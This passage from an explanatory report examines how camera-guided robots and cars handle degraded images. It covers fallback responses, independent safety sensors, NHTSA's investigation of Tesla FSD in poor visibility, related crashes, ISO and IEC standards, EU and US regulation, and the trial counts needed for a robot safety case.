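| Response | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Motion blur, or people nearby | The robot still acts on bad images if the lens is dirty |
| Hold still | A fixed arm with nothing dangerous in its hand | It may block someone's way or keep pressing on something |
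| Retreat | The hand is close to a person or a fragile object | Someone may have moved into the path |
| Clean or move the camera | Dirt, water drops, glare or a blocked view | It needs a wiper or a movable camera, and does nothing for darkness |
| Switch sensor | One camera has failed, or the room is dark | The policy must have learned to work with the other sensor |
| Call a person | The robot cannot fix the problem | Help takes time, and a remote operator may get the same bad picture |

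Holding still for a moment is a sensible first step for a fixed arm because it helps identify the cause of the poor image. If the picture becomes sharp, the problem was motion blur. If a blurred patch stays in the same part of the image when a wrist camera turns slightly, the lens is probably dirty. The arm can also retreat without a usable image by using its joint sensors to retrace its last movements, though it should move slowly.

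After some alarms, a robot can correct the problem instead of stopping. In a demonstration by Podolinsky and colleagues, VLA-TuG raised an alarm as a robot was about to miss a mushroom. The system paused the policy, moved the wrist camera towards the mushroom and resumed the policy, and the robot picked the mushroom up. Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure how often such corrections work.

### When stopping is dangerous

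A fixed arm can usually stop safely because its base is bolted down and brakes can hold its joints. But if the arm has trapped someone's hand against a table, it has to release the hand instead of holding still.

Other machines need power and control to avoid an accident when they stop. If a walking robot's motors switch off halfway through a step, it falls on whatever is beside it, so it has to put its foot down and find its balance first. A drone falls if its rotors stop. It can hover until its battery runs low, but many drones use cameras to hold their position. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, so it should slow down, switch on its hazard lights and reach the hard shoulder, which requires some working view of the road.

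Staying still is also a poor choice for a robot holding a pan of hot oil. Its arm may overheat or lose power, and a child may walk underneath. The robot has to put the pan down, but it may normally use the blurred camera to find a clear surface.

The designer has to plan a way for the robot to end each task safely without the failed sensor. For example, before lifting a hot pan, the robot could record the position of an empty, heatproof spot. If its camera then fails, it can use its joint sensors to return there. If it can't find such a spot, it shouldn't pick up the pan.

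### Protection that does not depend on the model

A policy can sometimes fail without producing any of these signals. For example, it may mistake a hand for a cup in an image that looks normal, predict the same movement each time and make steady progress towards the hand. The detectors described above would probably miss this error, since most of them depend on the policy's own images, features or predictions.

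An independent distance sensor, such as a laser scanner, can still protect the person. It doesn't have to recognise a hand, only to measure that something is too close. A separate controller then slows or stops the arm, and the learned policy cannot override it. The sensor has to react at a distance of at least:

S = u·(t + v/a) + v·t + v²/(2a)

Here u is the person's speed, v the arm's speed, t the reaction time and a the arm's braking deceleration. The first term is how far the person walks before the arm stops, and the other two add up to how far the arm travels. For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, an arm moving at 0.5, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, S is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.05, or about 0.8 metres. Halving the arm's speed reduces S to about 0.54 metres. Most of the distance comes from the person's movement, so even a slow arm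 needs early warning.

A robot that hands someone a cup has to come within reach of them. A force limit can make this safer. Sensors in the joints measure unexpected resistance, and the controller stops or reverses the arm before it pushes dangerously hard. Because the limit acts only after contact, the arm also has to move slowly enough for the first impact to be harmless. A force limit doesn't protect people from a knife or a hot pan, which can injure them even with a light touch.

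An extra sensor is valuable when it fails independently of the policy. If the policy fails to avoid a person once in 1,000 encounters and the laser scanner independently fails once in 1,000, both fail together once in a million encounters. But if steam blinds both the camera and the laser scanner, their failures are no longer independent, and joint failures are far more common than once in a million. A force sensor is a useful addition because steam does not affect it.

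## What do accidents and investigations of camera-guided machines show?

Road vehicles provide the largest record of camera-guided machines working among people. Millions of cars steer or brake with the help of cameras, and companies in the United States must report many of their crashes. Some of these crashes happened in glare, fog or dust, and the driver got no useful warning that the cameras were impaired. Many others had different causes, and the reports don't show how often a bad image leads to an accident.

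Cars differ from household and factory robots in ways that limit the comparison. Fog is a much bigger problem for a car than for a robot arm at a table, because the car has to recognise objects 100 metres away. Wipers clean the glass in front of a car's main cameras. Most cars also have a driver who can take over, while a robot folding towels in an empty house has no one to step in. But low sun and dirt can affect both, and both need to detect when an image has become too poor to act on.

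### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone. Despite the name, drivers must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into how FSD performs in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

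By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, still with one death and one injury. It then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, which covers the estimated 3,203,754 cars equipped with FSD. NHTSA has not established that all of them have a defect. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), also lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

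In 2024 NHTSA asked whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. Its later engineering analysis focuses on a more specific alleged defect in Tesla's degradation detection system, the software that should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Thick dust blocks any camera's view, but a car that detects the problem in time can still slow down or alert its driver.

### Late and missing warnings

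NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the crashes NHTSA found through Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to the agency's summary of the inquiry's first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

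A late alert is of little use at motorway speed. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking. Decelerating at 7 metres per second squared, the car then needs another 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres to stop. To avoid hitting a stationary car, the driver therefore needs the alert about 109 metres away from it, or 3.6 seconds before impact at that speed. A driver alerted one second before impact will hit the car before starting to brake.

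In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, many of them about this delay. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and switch itself off. It also asks which conditions FSD cannot recognise, and how many correct detections, missed detections and false alarms two versions of the detector produced. Another request concerns changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and any effect on missed detections.

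In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Electrek (2026) describes this as softening the warning, which is fair, since a driver watching the road can easily miss a silent message on a screen. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as frequent false alarms that taught drivers to ignore the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reason and for any studies of how the change affected safety.

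The letter also lists 15 public claims by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to watch the road in fog, when the driver is most likely to need to intervene. The head of NHTSA's defects office had already objected to a feature that suggested FSD to drowsy drivers, warning Tesla that it could encourage people to rely too much on the system (Topka, 2025).

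A warning to the driver does not help in a car without one. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with Cybercabs that have no steering wheel or pedals. Passengers cannot brake or steer if dust impairs the cameras, so the car has to respond safely by itself. EA26002 does not cover the Cybercab.

As of early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the details of each crash. The headline of Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* overstates the evidence, since NHTSA can close an engineering analysis without a recall. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot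 or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report further deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems was on. The fact that a system was on doesn't by itself show that poor images contributed, so these crashes cannot simply be added to the nine.

### Are cameras enough?

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. In a post on X in August 2025, Musk argued that extra sensors make a car less safe because the software cannot determine which reading is right when radar or lidar conflicts with the cameras. Conflicting readings are a real problem, since older car radars could mistake a bridge or a metal sign for an obstacle and make the car brake hard for no reason. Other developers typically add radar and lidar to their cameras, as Automotive Dive notes, and accept the extra work of combining the readings.

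Probability theory offers an answer to Musk's question: the software should give each sensor a weight that depends on how reliable it is in the current conditions. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a stopped car is ahead. The radar reports a car, which it does 90 per cent of the time when one is there and 5 per cent of the time when none is. The camera reports a clear road. In good visibility, it does so for 1 per cent of stopped cars and 99 per cent of empty roads. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the odds that a car is ahead are:

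(1/99) × (0.90/0.05) × (0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.002

This is a probability of about 0.2 per cent, so the car should trust its camera and keep going. In thick fog, the camera might miss 95 per cent of stopped cars:

(1/99) × (0.90/0.05) × (0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.17

The probability is now about 15 per cent, which is high enough to justify slowing down. But the software reaches this figure only if it detects that fog has made the camera unreliable. If it used the figures for clear weather, it would ignore a correct warning from the radar. A system with radar therefore still needs the kind of detection that NHTSA is investigating.

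Tesla began developing a software update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Even in those three, a better warning might not have prevented the collision. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated system.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" stops glare from degrading its cameras' images. Musk described this as using the sensor's raw measurements without the usual image processing. The method may well help with moderate glare, because raw data can preserve differences in brightness that processing would discard, but it cannot recover detail lost to clipping, fog or dust.

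Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency calls particularly relevant to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision alone. NHTSA has requested the messages, tests and reports behind the document, which is not public. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出"雷达拯救我们"文件* (2026) suggests that Tesla may have known for a long time that removing radar was risky. The title is weak evidence for that, since the document could describe a few incidents, an old feature or a proposal that engineers later rejected.

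The case for an additional sensor is strongest for fog and dust, which radar penetrates well, and weaker for glare, where a better camera may be enough. Radar might not have prevented any of the nine crashes, because many car radars filter out stationary objects to avoid false alarms and detect pedestrians less reliably than vehicles. Settling the question would require driving cars with and without radar through the same fog and dust and counting both missed obstacles and needless stops.

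### Automatic braking in rain and darkness

Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have, has been tested under more controlled conditions. In 2021 the American Automobile Association sprayed water over the windscreens of four car models to simulate moderate to heavy rain. The cars hit a stationary target vehicle in 17 per cent of runs at 25 miles per hour and 33 per cent at 35. The water fell on the windscreen and not on the road ahead, so poor tyre grip probably does not explain the collisions. Insects and dirt on the glass made little difference. The test is good evidence that water in front of a camera can cause collisions, although newer systems may do better.

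In a 2022 study of real crashes, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars with and without braking systems that detect pedestrians. The systems reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27 per cent overall, but made no measurable difference on dark roads without street lights. Comparing both groups under the same conditions partly makes up for the lack of data on how far people drive at night. The study can't separate the effect of image noise from that of the limited reach of headlights, but in either case the camera received too little usable information about the pedestrian.

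In its letter, NHTSA leaves out conditions that a car can clear and notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. They often do, but the braking tests suggest that NHTSA should not assume that they will.

### Amazon's drones and the limits of extra sensors

Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed in light rain within minutes of each other at a test site in Oregon in December 2024. The fault was in the readings from the drones' lidar, not their cameras, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records that Bloomberg reported in 2025. A software update had made the lidar more sensitive to rain, and the drones' software wrongly registered that they had landed. It cut power to the propellers while the drones were still about 60 metres up.

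Amazon's previous model had switches on its underside that confirmed contact with the ground. The MK30 did not, though Amazon disputed that their absence caused the crashes. The drones had no independent check before an action they could not undo, and a switch of this kind would probably have helped because rain would not trigger it. The crashes support Musk's point that a sensor can introduce new errors, but they are a poor argument for relying on cameras alone.

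### Crashes with other causes

A car can crash in bad weather even when its camera image is good. NHTSA's earlier review of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, examined 956 crashes and excluded about half for reasons such as insufficient data. Of the remaining 467, NHTSA classed 211 as collisions with a vehicle or obstacle ahead, many of them severe because the driver was not paying attention. In another 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on wet surfaces, and a car can skid there even if its camera has a perfect view of the lane.

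A machine can also misinterpret adequate sensor data. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's radar and lidar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, more than the 3.6 seconds in the braking example above. The software kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly. The safety driver had been watching a video on a phone. A cleaner camera image would probably not have prevented the crash.

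A robot's fallback manoeuvre can sometimes cause harm. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

Most other official complaints about automated cars have no obvious connection with image quality. NHTSA is separately investigating FSD's traffic violations and listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, when it opened the case. A petition described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding near schools. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports on driverless vehicles that get in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. A misread sign could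 contribute to some of these incidents, but a driving policy can also make bad decisions from clear images.

### What crash records leave out

A count of crashes in fog means little without the distance driven in fog. Suppose 9 of every 100 crashes happen in poor visibility. The crash rate per kilometre is then almost five times as high as in other conditions if cars cover 2 per cent of their distance in poor visibility, but about 60 per cent lower if they cover 20 per cent. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, so Tesla's answer will probably not show whether its cars crash more often per kilometre in poor visibility.

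Human takeovers also hide failures. If drivers correct 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, the records show only one crash per 100 errors. The same software could crash far more often in a car without a driver, and so could a home robot that nobody is watching. NHTSA counts crashes in which FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash, so a late switch to manual driving does not remove a crash from the investigation. But its request for details of individual incidents covers only crashes. It leaves out incidents in which the driver braked in time, even though the images from the seconds before would show what the software missed.

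The crash reports are incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA received the report of the fatal November 2023 crash seven months after it happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes numerous other Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crash. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it says it has fixed. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints behind EA26002, so complaints have not made up for the missing reports.

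The public has even less information than the regulator. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the company's data on reduced visibility secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas with driver assistance on had stopped in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from its public reports. The cars might have braked for something that wasn't there, lost their camera view or stopped because the driver did not respond, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

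### Humanoids and home robots

Public records of accidents are far sparser for humanoids and home robots than for road vehicles. NHTSA's reporting order covers road vehicles and has no close equivalent for robots in homes. American employers must report work accidents that cause a death, an amputation, the loss of an eye or hospitalization. Those reports will usually leave out a robot that bruises a worker's hand or drops a hot pan next to someone. Investigators would also rarely have a reason to record whether the robot's lens was greasy.

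These robots have also worked too few hours to tell us much. If no accident happens in n hours, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n per hour, with 95 per cent confidence. The humanoid in BMW's Spartanburg pilot worked for about 1,250 hours. Even if it hurt nobody, the true rate could be as high as one injury every 417 hours, or roughly one every ten working weeks. Because BMW kept people behind barriers, the pilot provides almost no evidence about what the robot would do if it received a bad image while a person was within reach.

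## What evidence of safety do standards and laws require?

Accident records are too short to show whether camera-guided robots are safe around people, so makers have to gather most of the evidence through tests. Standards and laws determine who must provide this evidence and which hazards it must cover. Their requirements are most specific for sensors used only to detect people. For the learned policy that moves the arm, they largely let the maker decide which image distortions to test and how many trials are enough.

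Standards are usually voluntary, but the law can give them more weight. In the European Union, if a machine meets an officially listed "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

### Standards for industrial, service and balancing robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate safety standards for different kinds of robot. Their titles all begin with *Robotics*, so they are easiest to tell apart by number.

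In February 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) covers the robot itself, and Part 2 (2025) covers the complete installation, including the tool and the workpiece. Both apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Whether an arm is dangerous can depend on its tool, such as a sponge or a knife, so only a whole application can be validated for work alongside people. Part 2 therefore does not use the term "collaborative robot".

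Part 2 has clauses on lighting and environmental conditions. The lighting clause probably concerns workers' eyes more than cameras, since Part 2 refers to other standards on workplace lighting. It also refers to rules from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for sensors that protect people. It doesn't cover severe conditions outside the manufacturer's specifications, or the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform.

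Humanoids pose a further problem because many fall over if someone cuts their power. According to a proposal listed by BSI, the British standards body, existing standards do not address the hazards of robots that balance actively, which are already in use. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for workplaces. In June 2026 it was still under committee review, and a second part on installation is to follow. The draft excludes robots whose travel is solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a humanoid that a person steers by remote control to record training data.

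ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, applies in homes and shops. The 2014 edition requires makers to consider the hazard of wrong autonomous decisions. ISO registered the final draft of a new edition in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The new edition bases its requirements partly on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. An ISO draft from 2024 sets no requirements for service robots in road traffic, so a delivery robot that crosses a street would also need other rules.

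The parts of these standards most relevant to distorted images cover protective sensors, but the clearest treatment of a perception error comes from the car industry. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or performance is inadequate, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian in glare. Checking the camera for electrical faults would not reveal the problem, so developers have to look for the conditions that trigger it. The standard also covers activities after the car is in use. ISO began work on a second edition in October 2025. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but a robot maker could apply the same reasoning to a greasy lens.

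### How a protective camera has to cope with bad light

The most detailed requirements about poor images are in IEC TS 61496-4-3, a specification for fixed stereo cameras that detect people near a machine. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024). When such a device detects a person in a hazardous area, its output switches off and the machine goes to a safe state.

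The specification requires the device to work normally from 100 to 1,500 lux. Outside that range it may stop the machine, but even in complete darkness or direct sunlight it must not "fail to danger", which means that it no longer protects people but the machine keeps running. Cowling's arm worked about as well as before in the low-light room, which had only 45 lux. A protective camera built to the minimum requirement could have stopped the arm there, regardless of how well the policy performed.

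Testers place objects of different sizes in the detection zone. A cylinder 14 millimetres across represents a finger, and a sphere of up to 200 millimetres represents a body. They test low contrast with a grey object against a grey background, and also use black, white and reflective objects. The test lights include flashing beacons, fluorescent lamps and lamps that cast shadows. Some tests, such as those with a laser pointer or lamps of 3,000 lux, only require that the device doesn't fail to danger.

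The specification limits how long the device may take to respond to dirt on the camera window. If the dirt causes a complete loss of the stated detection capability, the output must switch off within the device's normal response time. If the dirt only weakens detection, the limit is five seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 8 metres in that time, so the longer limit is safe only if the weakened device can still detect people well enough to prevent an accident. The specification also rules out failure to danger during these five seconds.

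Within the detection zone, the device must detect the test object with a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Showing this by trials alone would take about 10 million detections without a miss. Instead, the specification lets manufacturers assume that random errors in the measured position follow a bell curve and add a safety margin of five standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 20 millimetres, the margin for random errors is 100 millimetres.

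A learned policy's position errors may be small in almost every image but reach half a metre when it mistakes a hand for a cup. A bell curve fitted to the small errors would greatly underestimate the probability of the large one.

The specification also does not address moving cameras or the recognition of complex object types, and outdoor use or changing backgrounds can require additional tests. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), known as IEC TS 62998-1, covers indoor and outdoor influences on detection, and robot makers can use it for sensors that lack a sufficiently complete standard of their own.

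The IEC is turning that specification into a full international standard. Voting on a draft, which Slovenia lists as *Varnost strojev* (2026), closed on 1 May 2026. The draft sets limits for dangerous failures caused by the environment and includes rules for combining sensors. It also provides for sensors to output confidence information along with their measurements. A controller needs this information to give each sensor the right weight, as the example of radar and a camera in fog showed.

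| Text | What it covers | Status | Poor sensing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | New edition in 2025 | Clauses on the environment and protective sensors |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition; replacement awaiting approval in June 2026 | Wrong autonomous decisions count as a hazard |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces | Committee draft in June 2026 | Excludes hazards from severe conditions |
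| IEC TS 61496-4-3 | Fixed stereo cameras that detect people | Published in 2022 | Tests for light, dirt, smoke and low contrast |
| IEC 62998-1 | Other protective sensors and combinations | 2019 specification; draft standard in 2026 | Indoor and outdoor influences on detection |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | 2022 edition; revision under way | Hazards from inadequate performance without a fault |

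### The EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Many older documents give 14 January, but that date was officially corrected, according to the machine safety consultancy IBF Solutions. Makers must show that a machine meets the regulation's essential health and safety requirements before they sell it. An independent body must take part in assessing safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is less clear whether this wording covers a model that learned before sale and no longer changes.

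The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. AI in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs a third-party assessment. Robustness is the duty most relevant to distorted images, but the Act specifies neither a range of light levels nor a maximum failure rate.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates and the division of work between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. According to the European Parliament, the requirements for AI safety components in products covered by sectoral EU law will now apply from 2 August 2028. By the same date, the Commission must move the high-risk requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, makers must still meet that regulation's existing safety requirements, and they can use harmonised standards written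 for the AI Act to help show that they do.

The new regulation also narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A vision system that stops an arm when it detects a person clearly qualifies. The policy that folds towels is harder to classify because a wrong movement can injure someone, but its purpose is convenience, which the European Union does not count as a safety function. If the law does not treat the policy as a safety component, the maker must still make the whole machine safe, but the AI-specific duties may not apply to the policy, which chooses the movements.

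### The United States and China

American law puts more of the duty on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, whether or not a standard covers the machine. Voluntary standards such as ANSI/RIA's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2020) help show how to do this. Companies that sell products to households must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. These duties give companies a reason to test, but they don't specify how a home robot should behave when its lens is dirty.

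China's industry ministry issued policy guidance on humanoids in 2023 that called for industry standards and stronger safety governance, but the guidance doesn't set a test for robots to pass. China also has a voluntary national standard for personal-care robots, based on the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, but any machine they sell in the EU must meet EU rules.

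### Building a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Suppose a company wants an arm to clear cups from a table in a staff canteen. It might aim to show that the arm has a dangerous failure, meaning one that could injure someone, in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. It could build the case in seven steps:

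1. State the operating conditions: the table, the types of cup, the light, the arm's speed and who may come within reach.
2. List the possible distortions and estimate how often each occurs, from several weeks of images and light measurements in the canteen.
3. Test each distortion alone at increasing severity. Simulation can help choose the tests, but the final ones need the physical arm and real dirt, steam and darkness.
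4. Test distortions together where they share a cause. Low light, for example, can bring noise and motion blur at the same time.
5. Set a limit for each distortion, with a margin below the level at which dangerous movements begin.
6. Prove the fallback by covering a lens or switching off the lights in the middle of a movement, with a dummy hand in the arm's path.
7. Monitor the robot in use, record near misses, and name someone who can take it out of service.

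Part of the result might look like this, with invented figures:

| Distortion | Share of tasks | Limit | Response beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | 5% | 100 lux at the table | Stop and call staff |
| Window glare | 1% | Any clipped pixels near a cup | Move the wrist camera, then stop if that fails |
| Grease on the lens | 10% | Sharpness three standard deviations below normal | Put the cup down slowly and ask for cleaning |
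| Dishwasher steam | 0.1% | Any visible steam | Retreat using the joint sensors |

The operating conditions have to meet the requirements of the strictest component. If the policy works at 45 lux but the protective camera needs 100 lux, the operating conditions have to specify a minimum of 100 lux.

Testing every combination is impractical. Eight distortions at three severity levels require 24 single tests and 252 tests of pairs (28 pairs, each with nine combinations of levels). The company therefore has to justify leaving some out. Steam and a dirty lens are likely to occur together near a dishwasher, while snow and steam are not. Images recorded by the canteen's cameras support these choices better than a standard list of distortions does.

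### How many trials are enough?

The formula that gave an upper limit after ten successes in a row also works for longer trials. If a robot completes n independent tasks without a dangerous failure, the upper limit for the probability p of such a failure, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show that p is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 tasks without a dangerous failure. Swinging towards someone's face counts as a dangerous failure even if the robot misses, but dropping a sock does not. The ten-trial studies described earlier are far too small to show this.

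At the pace of the BMW pilot, 30,000 tasks take about 417 hours, or 42 ten-hour shifts. A home robot that does ten tasks a day would need more than eight years to complete them. One dangerous failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 tasks, and two raise it to about 63,000. The company should decide in advance how to count failures and when to stop. Otherwise, it could extend the trial until the results look good.

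A robot that meets the requirement can also fail this test. If its true rate of dangerous failures is 1 in 100,000 tasks, a tenth of the maximum allowed, it still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one dangerous failure in 30,000 tasks.

Tasks in the same home are not independent, because they share that home's hazards. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks in each of 30 homes and nothing dangerous happens. Even if 1,000 tasks are enough to expose any hazard a home contains, the company has tested only 30 homes, so up to about 10 per cent of all homes could still contain a hazard that the trial missed, such as a window that blinds the camera every afternoon.

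Deliberate tests of rare conditions are more informative than ordinary running time. If glare affects 1 per cent of tasks, 30,000 ordinary tasks include only about 300 with glare. If the robot completes those 300 without a failure, that shows only that its failure rate in glare is below 1 per cent. Another 2,700 tasks without a failure, with a lamp aimed at the table, would lower that limit to 0.1 per cent.

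A separate protective system can also cut the number of trials. Suppose the company wants to show fewer than one injury in 100,000 tasks. Testing the whole robot directly would take 300,000 tasks without an injury. The company could instead test the policy and the protective stop separately. Showing that the policy moves dangerously in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks takes 300 trials, and showing that the stop fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies takes 3,000. If the two failures are independent, multiplying these limits gives 1 in 100,000 after 3,300 trials, with at least 90 per cent confidence. The company also has to test the two systems together in steam and other conditions that could blind both.

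### Updates and changed conditions

The 30,000 tasks are evidence for one version of the policy in one set of conditions. Retraining can change how a policy responds to any image, including images that the old version handled safely. If a company has 100 robots that each do ten tasks a day, it needs 30 days to collect 30,000 tasks. With monthly updates, the evidence for each version would be complete just as the next one replaced it. Test-time adaptation makes this evidence even harder to collect, because a method such as SALT changes the policy during a task.

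Makers can preserve some of the evidence by keeping the protective stop separate and unchanged. They can also run the new policy on recorded images and look for movements that differ from the old policy's. This check is useful, but recorded images do not show what would have happened after a different movement, so the new policy should start on a few robots under supervision.

The Machinery Regulation can require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", including a digital one, but its definition covers only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so a planned monthly update may fall outside it. Experience with an older version also cannot replace tests under IEC TS 62998-1, which does not address the argument that a component is "proven in use".

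A change in conditions can invalidate the evidence of safety even if the robot stays the same. Suppose the robot fails dangerously in 0.5 per cent of tasks with glare and never otherwise. In a canteen where glare affects 1 per cent of tasks, the overall rate is 0.5 in 10,000, which is half the limit. In a room with large west-facing windows, where glare affects 20 per cent of tasks, the rate is 10 in 10,000, or ten times the limit. The company should therefore monitor light and image quality as well as accidents, so that it can detect such a change before someone gets hurt.

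### Do fixed rules slow down useful robots?

Detailed rules can keep a useful machine from being used for reasons unrelated to its risk. A small company may be unable to afford 30,000 trials, and a robot that lifts heavy parts could prevent back injuries during the years it takes to approve a standard. The European Union acknowledges that late standards made complying with the AI Act more burdensome than expected. Rules written for current sensors may also be poorly suited to future ones.

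Waiting for complete standards is also unrealistic. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key standards are being adapted more slowly than the technology is developing. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without cages within 18 months, well before the rules are ready. He quotes Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who argues that makers should be able to show how they learn from unexpected failures. iMerit could profit from that work, but the argument is sound because a polished demonstration doesn't show what a robot does in rare conditions.

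Staged use answers much of the objection. A company can first run the robot behind a barrier, where a dangerous movement hurts nobody but still counts as evidence. It can then admit trained adults while the arm moves slowly and carries only light, blunt objects. Halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter, so an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms has 1.25 joules at 0.5 metres per second and 0.31 joules at 0.25 metres per second. The company can introduce faster movement and more difficult lighting once the records support them.

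The EU's 2026 regulation expands the options for testing high-risk AI in real conditions. For machinery, member states may allow such tests if they first set up a framework that protects health and safety. A company could therefore collect evidence in a real warehouse before it meets all the requirements for general sale.

The approach works less well in homes. A factory can keep out children, fix the lamps and have someone clean the lens at the start of each shift, but a family will not follow such rules for long. The first home robots may therefore need limits built into the machine, such as a low top speed, a weak grip and a ban on handling hot pans. These limits make the robots less useful, but they also make their safety less dependent on the camera image.
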